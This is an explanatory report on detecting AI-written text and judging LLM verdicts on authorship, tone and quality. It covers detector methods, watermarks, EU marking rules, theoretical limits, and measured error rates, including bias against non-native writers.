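# Detecting AI-generated text, and how far to trust a chatbot's verdict on authorship, tone or quality

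## What is being judged and how a judgement can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text by predicting one word-piece after another. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an LLM set up for conversation. LLM-generated text now appears in schoolwork, scientific papers and product reviews, and people who want to know where a text came from can use a detector or a chatbot. A detector is software built for that purpose, and it returns a score or a label. A chatbot will give a verdict if someone pastes in the text and asks, and it will also assess the text's tone and quality. Researchers use LLMs to assess text on a large scale, and an LLM used this way is called an LLM judge.

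A verdict on authorship concerns a fact, since either a person wrote the text or a model did, and a complete record of the writing would settle which. No record could settle a question of tone, because tone depends on the reader and the situation. If a manager replies only "Noted", one colleague can find it efficient and another cold, and neither has misread it. Quality depends on a standard, so a paragraph that earns top marks in a lab report may be dull in a short story. The same edit can matter to one of these questions and not to another. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change of register, which should change a verdict on tone but not a verdict on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence.

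A researcher can test a tool on authorship by collecting texts of known origin, such as essays from before ChatGPT existed and fresh output from a model, and counting the tool's mistakes. For tone, and for most of what people mean by quality, the researcher can only compare the tool's verdicts with the opinions of human raters. Raters disagree with one another, so even an excellent tool can match them only up to a point.

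### What "AI-written" can mean

Authorship is often more mixed than the question "human or AI?" allows. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, use the word "genesis" for the history of how a text was produced. They label each token (a word or piece of a word) as human, AI or mixed. The mixed label covers cases such as a person's sentence that an AI has corrected. To record these histories, they had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit, prompt and model reply. In each session, a participant wrote one text alone and then three with an LLM available.

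How a text was produced is a matter of fact, but whether it counts as "AI-generated" depends on a rule. The simplest rule sets a cut-off for the share of tokens labelled AI. If a model supplied 40% of an essay's tokens, the essay is AI-generated under a 30% cut-off and human under a 50% cut-off. Dycke and colleagues found that studies often leave the cut-off unstated, so two studies can label the same essay differently and report accuracy figures that can't be compared. Mixed tokens don't count towards the AI share, so this rule could classify a human draft as human even if a model corrected it from start to finish.

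That last case is common enough to need a name, and this report's term for it is AI-edited text.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a test collection of 23,400 texts, handle texts of mixed human and AI origin by separating the source of the content from the source of the wording. If a student drafts an essay and has a chatbot polish it, the content is human and the wording is the machine's. Other schemes divide the range between human and AI more finely. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) has two grades of AI involvement between fully human and fully AI, and *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) has a six-step scale from no AI to a structured multi-step pipeline. The field has not settled on any of these schemes. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, see a deeper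 difficulty in that human and machine text differ in how they are produced, but a detector can examine only the finished words, which overlap considerably.

A chatbot normally keeps no record of the texts it has produced, so when someone pastes in an essay and asks "did you write this?", it can only infer an answer from the text. OpenAI's *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* states that ChatGPT has no "knowledge" of what it generated, and describes its answers to such questions as "random". The first claim still holds, but "random" is too strong for the best models of late 2026, which can often infer from style whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

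Memory features are a partial exception. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on a user's own past chats, though it does not retain every detail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar feature that searches the user's previous conversations. When a teacher asks either chatbot about a student's essay, it can therefore search, at most, the teacher's own chats.

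### Error rates and the threshold

Most detectors give each text a score, higher for text that looks more machine-like, and flag everything above a threshold. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI texts missed. Suppose a detector scores 200 texts from 0 to 100, and people wrote 100 of them and a model the other 100. With made-up figures, three possible thresholds might give these results:

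| Threshold | Human texts flagged (of 100) | AI texts missed (of 100) | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 70 | 3 | 15 | 3% | 15% |
| 90 | 1 | 40 | 1% | 40% |

The texts and their scores are the same in every row. With the threshold raised from 50 to 90, the detector wrongly flags nine fewer human writers but misses 35 more AI texts. Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged text is AI-written, which also depends on the share of AI texts among those checked.

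The best row depends on how much harm each error does. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest rate of one error that it will tolerate. A university might cap false accusations at 1%, which leaves only the threshold of 90 in the table, and then decide whether it can accept 40 missed texts. BFI's research brief of the same title (2025) also describes a more neutral rule, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts flagged. In the table, that rule selects 50 (95 minus 10, against 85 minus 3 and 60 minus 1), which falsely flags one human text in ten.

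A researcher can set the threshold using only human texts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) set it at the 99th percentile of the scores of 30,925 human-written abstracts, so that 1% of them scored at or above it. That false positive rate is guaranteed only for texts of the same kind. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold meant to give 5% false positives on 200-token passages gave 29% on 10-token passages with Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models. With a simpler detector, based on how predictable the words are to one model, the rate on 10-token passages was 1%.

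Changing a detector's threshold cannot make up for an unclear definition of AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on scientific abstracts that an AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged about 80% of them at every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 did not reduce that share, but it increased the share of AI rewrites that Pangram missed from 10.5% to 13.5%. The flags on lightly edited abstracts are errors only if light editing doesn't count as AI writing.

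Some detectors also return a "Mixed" verdict, which researchers count in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group, tested detectors on passages written entirely by AI and counted "Mixed" as a miss. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* tested a commercial detector on AI rewrites and counted any label other than fully human-written as a catch. The same set of verdicts can therefore give different false-negative rates, depending on how "Mixed" is counted.

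To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores above a randomly chosen human one. The 200 texts above make 10,000 pairs of one AI text and one human text, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the AI text scores higher, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

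A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be of little use for accusing anyone. Perrone and Romano ran FastDetectGPT, a freely available detector, on human texts that an LLM had rewritten. Its AUROC was 0.874, so it correctly ranked about seven in eight pairs of a human text and a rewritten one, but at a threshold with 1% false positives it caught only 30.8% of the rewritten texts. The figures are compatible because AUROC depends on all the human texts, whereas the 1% threshold depends on the few that look most machine-written.

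### Reliability and validity

A chatbot that labels every text "AI-written" would give the same wrong answer about a chapter of Jane Austen every time. It would be perfectly reliable, because reliability means giving the same verdict again, but it would have no validity, which means giving the right one.

Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's stability does not guarantee any minimum level of validity, and their experiment suggests that real judges are much more stable than valid. They asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits left the correct verdict unchanged and others reversed it. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger or broader. At a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that left the correct verdict unchanged but changed it after only 31.9% of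 the edits that reversed it, so getting the same answer twice from a chatbot is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Detectors raise the same problem. They are supposed to measure machine authorship, but Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that a high benchmark score shows only that a detector can separate texts labelled human from texts labelled AI in one dataset. It might be doing so by topic or length.

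Consistency statistics cannot show whether a judge's marks are correct, as a small experiment in Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each contained. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks, too close to tell them apart. Comparing the model's marks with the known contents of the answers showed that it gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and withheld credit for 0.1% of those present. Calculating these false-positive and false-negative rates requires an answer key.

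### Agreement with human raters

Where no answer key exists, researchers measure agreement with people. The raw percentage is flattering, because two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person label the same emails, and each calls half of them "warm" and half "cold". If their labels were unrelated, they would both choose "warm" for a quarter of the emails and "cold" for another quarter, so they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

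Kappa can look alarmingly low when nearly all the labels are the same, so it should be reported alongside the raw agreement rate. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three law students whether an LLM's analyses of human-rights cases contained each of four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.14. Almost every answer was yes, and working backwards from these two figures gives a chance agreement of about 96.5%. That leaves very little room for agreement beyond chance, which is what kappa measures.

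A common measure for marks on a scale is rank correlation. It is 1 when two raters put the texts in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. It ignores how high or low the marks are, so a judge that marks every essay two points below the human rater has a rank correlation of 1 even though it never gives the same mark. Other correlations have the same weakness, so *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first test. A judge that passes must then show an average kappa within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80 in that study.

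A judge's kappa is hard to interpret without the kappa between two humans for comparison. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an LLM judge labelled what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disputed it. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.52, which looks mediocre alone but is close to the 0.54 between two humans.

Disagreement among people can also make a judge's failure hard to interpret. Raina and colleagues had three LLM judges rate how thorough the legal reasoning was. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa) of 0.41 against 0.09. However, each judge's rank correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges were reliable but not valid substitutes for people. That may well be right, but the students' marks bunched near the top of the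 scale and barely agreed beyond chance. Their average is therefore an unreliable standard, and even a very good judge would have had trouble tracking it.

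## How AI-text detectors work

*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024), a survey from Canada's National Research Council, sorts detection methods into three groups: statistical analysis of the wording, classifiers trained on examples, and watermarks, which are signals that a model's provider hides in the output.

### Perplexity

An LLM writes by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one, usually from among the likeliest. (Strictly these are tokens, but whole words keep the examples simple.) People choose less predictably. A detector can therefore run a text through a language model of its own, note the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and combine these into one number:

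perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p)

N is the number of words, and p is the probability of each word given the words before it. Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model.

Suppose a model assigns the four words of a sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. A sentence with less predictable wording might get 0.5, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.04. The product is then 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if the writer had chosen each word from ten equally likely options.

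*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared the perplexity of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Measured with GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, the median perplexity was about 26 for the human answers and 6 for ChatGPT's. Ranking texts by perplexity alone gave an AUROC of roughly 0.89 to 0.93, depending on the texts and the model used to measure perplexity. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

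Some detectors also use "burstiness", which is how much surprise varies across a text. According to Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the first version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined burstiness with perplexity. Baidya and colleagues calculated burstiness by dividing the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities by their mean. Three sentences with perplexities of 9, 10 and 11 score 0.08, and three with 4, 6 and 20 score 0.71, although both sets average 10. Human writing tends to look more like the second set.

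Perplexity has a serious weakness, which *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls the "capybara problem". If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer is predictable given the request. But the detector processes only the answer, where "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an unlikely pair, so it computes a high perplexity and classifies the text as human-written.

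### Comparing a text with what a machine would write

One remedy is to compare a passage with slightly altered copies of itself, so that an odd topic affects the passage and the copies alike. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *DetectGPT* that a model's output tends to sit near a local peak of the model's own probabilities, so almost any small change makes it less likely. A small change to a human sentence may make it either more or less likely.

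DetectGPT first makes 100 altered copies of a passage. For each copy, it blanks out two-word stretches until they cover 15% of the passage, and a language model called T5 fills the gaps. The model suspected of writing the passage then computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy. DetectGPT subtracts the copies' average from the original's log-probability, and a large positive difference suggests that a machine wrote the passage. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training examples. On the same model's text for another dataset, SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.79.

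DetectGPT works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT did not provide. It can use another model's probabilities instead, with some loss of accuracy. Scoring 100 copies is also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), the method behind the free detector that Perrone and Romano tested, saves time by evaluating alternative words at each position instead of rewriting the passage.

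Binoculars, the detector built by Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models and no altered copies. It first measures how surprising the text is to one model. Then, at each position, it takes the other model's predictions for the next word and measures how surprising those would be to the first. The result, called cross-perplexity, is an estimate of how surprising a machine's own continuation would have been at the same points. The score is a ratio:

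Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

A strange topic raises both the measured and the expected surprise, so its effect on their ratio largely cancels out. In the capybara example, the text's surprise was 2.20 on the log scale, which is high even for human writing. The ratio was only 0.73, which implies an expected surprise of about 3.0. Binoculars flags anything below 0.901, so it correctly flagged the passage.

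The ratio can still misclassify famous human texts as machine-written, because models have memorised them and predict their words easily. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, and two more of the 11 famous texts in the test also fell below the threshold. Hans and colleagues say this is consistent with the score's purpose, which is to measure whether a similar language model could have produced the text. That is a reasonable defence of the statistic, but it means the score can't establish who wrote a text.

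### Trained classifiers

The other main approach is to train a detector on examples of both kinds of text. Developers usually start with a language model that has already been trained on ordinary text, show it passages labelled "human" or "AI", and adjust its weights until its answers match the labels. They don't have to specify which features to look for.

This freedom also lets a classifier rely on topic or length, the risk that Pudasaini and colleagues pointed out. Emi and Spero, the founders of Pangram, tried to prevent this with "mirror prompts". For each human review, they asked an LLM to review the same business with the same star rating at about the same length. For a student essay, they had the LLM suggest a title for the original and then write a new essay with that title. They also removed giveaways such as an opening "Sure, here is an essay", because the classifier would otherwise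 have learned to look only for those.

Adding more random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples per type of text. By then, most pairs were too easy for the classifier to learn from, and accuracy stayed at or below 98%. Emi and Spero therefore searched for harder examples by running the classifier over about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. They collected texts that it wrongly flagged, had an LLM write a mirror of each, and retrained the classifier on both. They repeated this until the classifier stopped improving. They report that the false-positive rate on human texts kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. Those texts came from the same collections as the training pool, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier performs on unfamiliar kinds of writing. The next section covers independent measurements.

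A classifier can also use features chosen by people. Baidya and colleagues built one that uses more than 60 such features, including burstiness, readability scores and the frequency of phrases such as "it is worth noting". On data similar to its training data, it did as well as the neural classifiers, and its developers could see which features it relied on.

### What detectors respond to

Much of what detectors pick up seems to be the style of chatbot assistants rather than something common to all machine-written text. Developers first train a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives, then turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and human preferences. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two stages. The researchers gave both versions of the same models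 the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles, and kept only continuations close in length to the originals.

Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% of the assistants' and 2.9% of the base models'. All of these texts were machine-written, so a detector that recognised machine authorship in general would have flagged both groups at similar rates. The gap matters little for most users, because the chatbots they use are assistants. But a low score is weak evidence of a human author if the writer could have used a base model.

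Classifiers also learn quirks of their training data. Baidya and colleagues trained and tested detectors on two collections of answers. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs answers from a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations with those of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The researchers matched the human and AI answers for length so that detectors couldn't use length to tell them apart. When training and test texts came from the same collection, four of the five neural classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on both collections, and the fifth, DeBERTa-v3, reached 0.991 and 0.953. When the classifiers were trained on one collection and tested on the other, the five scored between 0.876 and 0.974.

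The loss looks worse in terms of accuracy, as these results for detectors trained on HC3 show:

| Detector | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 84% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 57% |
| Chosen features (XGBoost) | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 73% |

On the ELI5 dataset, a DeBERTa-v3 detector usually gave AI answers higher AI scores than the human answers they were paired with. But the human answers averaged 0.85 out of 1, so a threshold that worked on the HC3 dataset wrongly flagged most of them as AI-written.

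Some of the loss probably comes from how each collection was put together. The change of generator does not seem to be the main cause, because RoBERTa kept an AUROC of at least 0.976 when five unfamiliar models answered HC3's questions. Baidya and colleagues attribute the loss to the change of domain, but about 70% of the questions in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so a change of subject can't fully explain it.

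Pudasaini and colleagues found direct signs of this kind of dependence. They trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features, such as vocabulary range and readability, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the verdicts. The most influential features differed markedly between two standard benchmarks. In one, much of the human writing was fiction or came from people who had been told to disguise their style. The other drew on Wikipedia, Reddit and how-to articles.

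### Watermarks and the law on marking

A watermark is a signal that the provider plants in text as the model writes, so a detector doesn't have to guess from style. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each step, the last few tokens seed a random number generator, which marks a fixed share of the vocabulary as "green". The software then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but a checker who knows the rule can rebuild each green list and count how many tokens fall on them.

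If T is the number of tokens, γ the green share of the vocabulary and g the number of green tokens found, the test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the average for unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 tokens of unmarked text should include about 100 green ones. If the checker finds 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Chance would produce a surplus that large in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the true rate of false alarms can be somewhat higher because the z-score is an approximation.

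The test is much weaker on short texts. In a 40-token text with the same proportion of green tokens, 26 of 40, z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score at least that high by chance. The scheme also works only where the model has a choice of words. If a sentence has to name the capital of France, the model will write "Paris" whether or not that token is green.

Anthropic's Claude uses a related watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, in which a secret key decides the winner of a tournament between candidate words. Anthropic states that every Claude model launched on or after August 2, 2026 supports marking from launch, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and that it is adding support to older models. By November 8, it had added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to its list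 of supported models.

The date reflects Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which covers the marking of AI-generated content. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic had signed the accompanying code of practice. The rules require providers to mark synthetic content where this is technically feasible, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*. They also affect OpenAI and Google, as TechRadar's *‘I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers'* noted in August.

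People who publish AI text have a separate, narrower duty. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, they generally have to disclose that the text is AI-generated only if it informs the public on certain topics of public interest. They are exempt if a person with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text and documented the review. EU law therefore does not require students or office workers to declare every use of a chatbot.

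A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text (Southern, *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, 2026). The writer may have used an unmarked model, or the passage may be too short or too factual to hold a mark. Claude's watermark survives copying and some editing, but Emi and Spero cite studies in which paraphrasing with a second model defeated other watermarks. Even if a person drafts a press release and only asks Claude to clean it up or translate it, the result could carry the mark, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A watermark is therefore evidence of where the wording came from, but not the content.

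Outsiders also can't easily check for a watermark themselves. Desyatirikov had neither Anthropic's key nor access to its detection service, so he tried to find the watermark by sending Claude Fable 5.1 specially designed prompts and analysing its word choices. Ten versions of a published test found nothing, although the same test worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Another model with no watermark could also produce a pattern of the same size. The audit was therefore inconclusive, even though Anthropic says the model is watermarked.

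### The theoretical limit

Without a watermark, a detector's accuracy is limited by how much human and AI writing overlap. Theorists measure the difference between them with the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest gap, over all properties a text could have, between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts with that property. Suppose 70% of AI texts and 20% of human texts have some property, and no other property has a larger gap. TV is then 0.5. A detector that flags exactly the texts with this property misses 30% of the AI texts and flags 20% of the human ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is wrong 25% of the time. No detector can do better, because the lowest possible error rate in this case is ½(1 − TV), as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) sets out.

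Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.875, and an AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The constraint is tighter for anyone who must avoid false accusations because, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, the share of AI texts caught can exceed the false-positive rate by no more than TV. At a TV of 0.5 and 1% false positives, even a perfect detector would catch at most 51% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as models imitate people more closely, TV will shrink and detection will become unreliable.

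Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but disputed the pessimistic conclusion. They argued that TV depends on how much text the detector sees. Two sources may be hard to distinguish using one sentence but easy using a hundred, because small differences add up. As the number of samples grows, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so if that distance halves, the detector needs about four times as many samples.

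This reply is correct, but it helps a social media company with a thousand posts from one account more than a teacher with one essay. The simplest version assumes independent samples, but the sentences of an essay depend on one another. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that Chakraborty and colleagues also covered dependent samples. Still, longer text does not guarantee that the error will approach zero. Both sides also assume that the detector knows exactly how people and models write. A real detector learns only from examples, and the person under suspicion may write differently from all of them.

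The limit alone doesn't show how good current detectors are, because TV is unknown and a real detector may perform far below the limit. Measured results are more informative, and the formula can be worked backwards from them to estimate a minimum TV. RoBERTa's AUROC of 0.9994 on HC3 is possible only if TV for those texts was at least about 0.96, which means the human and ChatGPT answers in that collection barely overlapped.

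There is no strong reason to expect the overlap between human and AI text to grow just because models become more capable. Mitchell and colleagues found that their detector still worked well on the largest public models of the time, and suggested that total variation distance (TV) may not track a model's size or ability. One possible explanation, based on the results of Anand and colleagues, is that training chatbots to be helpful and polished moves their writing away from ordinary human text. Users can reduce the distance by having a model imitate human writing, and providers can increase it by adding a watermark.

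## How often detectors are wrong

Published false-positive rates for AI-text detectors range from 0% to 100%, sometimes within the same study. Most are probably right for the tool, settings and texts tested. They differ so much partly because "detector" covers both old research code and commercial products that their makers keep updating.

### The detectors of 2023

Much of detectors' reputation for false accusations comes from one early test. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

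Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to low perplexity, meaning that the text was easy to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged were more predictable than the rest, as one would expect from learners who rely on a small stock of common words. To test the explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of both sets. Simpler wording raised the average flag rate for the American essays from 5% to 57%, and richer wording lowered the rate for the TOEFL essays from 61% to 12%. The second result is perverse because the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after AI had edited them.

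The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two groups of writers differed in age and type of exam as well as native language, so the vocabulary experiment, which changed the wording of the same essays, is better evidence than the comparison between the groups.

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it in July, citing low accuracy. It had not released a replacement by the time *AI for scientific integrity*, a review of software for checking manuscripts, was published. The review also describes a 2023 test on questions from 32 university courses, in which OpenAI's detector missed 49% of ChatGPT's answers and GPTZero missed 32%.

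### Non-native writers since then

The large bias that Liang and colleagues found does not seem to persist in the best commercial detectors, at least for essays of a few hundred words. The best evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so almost any flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 is an error. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants in those years, and Pangram from 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or people who had taken the TOEFL or a similar test.

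About half of all applicants came from institutions abroad, and the overall error rates leave little room for a gap between them and the rest. If their share was similar before ChatGPT, GPTZero would have wrongly flagged at most about 1.6% of them, even if all its errors fell on this group. But applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, so the result may not hold for beginners.

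Detector companies also report low false-positive rates for second-language writers. Pangram puts its rate at 0.032% on second-language English, against 0.01% in general. It also cites an evaluation by Turnitin, whose detector is among the most widely deployed, with rates of 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers on texts of at least 300 words. However, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin found a significant difference between the two groups on texts under 300 words, which are shorter than the company recommends.

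Learners' English is still more predictable than native English, so the improvement must come from the detectors. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured Liang and colleagues' essays again with a newer model. Its entropy scores convert to a typical perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. In Czech, non-native writers had the higher perplexity, about 32 compared with 24 for native schoolchildren, because learners of Czech make many grammatical errors and misspelt words are hard to predict. Three kinds of Czech detector, one of them commercial, showed no systematic bias against non-native writers. The paper also found that current detectors can work well without relying on perplexity.

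Free detectors differ widely in how many documents they flag. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers from the files of an English editing company, before and after a human editor corrected them. On the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022, Binoculars flagged almost nothing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and the four detectors that use simple word statistics flagged practically everything. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. A detector that flags every document at that threshold may simply need a different one, so the highest rates are poor evidence of what these methods can do. The study also had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't measure bias against non-native ones.

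The paper shows that style alone can change a detector's score. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the documents before human editing and 32% after, while MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 17% before and 8% after. The paper's tables differ on the exact size of these shifts, but not on their direction. The authors and content stayed the same, and no AI had rewritten anything in those years.

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, compared native and non-native writers by running GPTZero and two other popular web tools on 72 abstracts from before ChatGPT. He concluded that the tools' errors fell disproportionately on non-native authors and on some disciplines. This is weaker evidence than the admissions data, because each group had 36 abstracts and the study classified authors by the country of their institution. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every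 popular tool has solved the problem.

Other groups could be at risk too. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found considerable false positives on social-media text, with more on liberal political posts than on conservative ones. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes only anecdotal evidence of false accusations against autistic writers.

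### Recent tests of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas, who proposed the policy cap, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector built on RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres: news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Each of four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage.

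At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed 1% to 3% of the AI passages and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 3%, depending on the model that wrote them. Originality.ai missed 3% of Gemini's passages but 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

The RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 95% of the human passages. It is a different detector from the RoBERTa classifier that did so well on ChatGPT's answers in the previous section. Park and colleagues got a similar rate, 93%, when they ran what appears to be the same kind of detector on non-native writing, so it seems to fail on human writing in general.

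In mid-2026 Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial tools on newer models. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two pieces on the same topic, one from a prompt of a few words and one imitating the author's style.

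| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific imitations missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |
| Fiction imitations missed (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The detectors caught almost all the plainly prompted text but missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. Scientific prose was the hardest genre for all three, possibly because scientists write in a fairly uniform style, which leaves fewer differences for a detector to find. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only four of Claude's.

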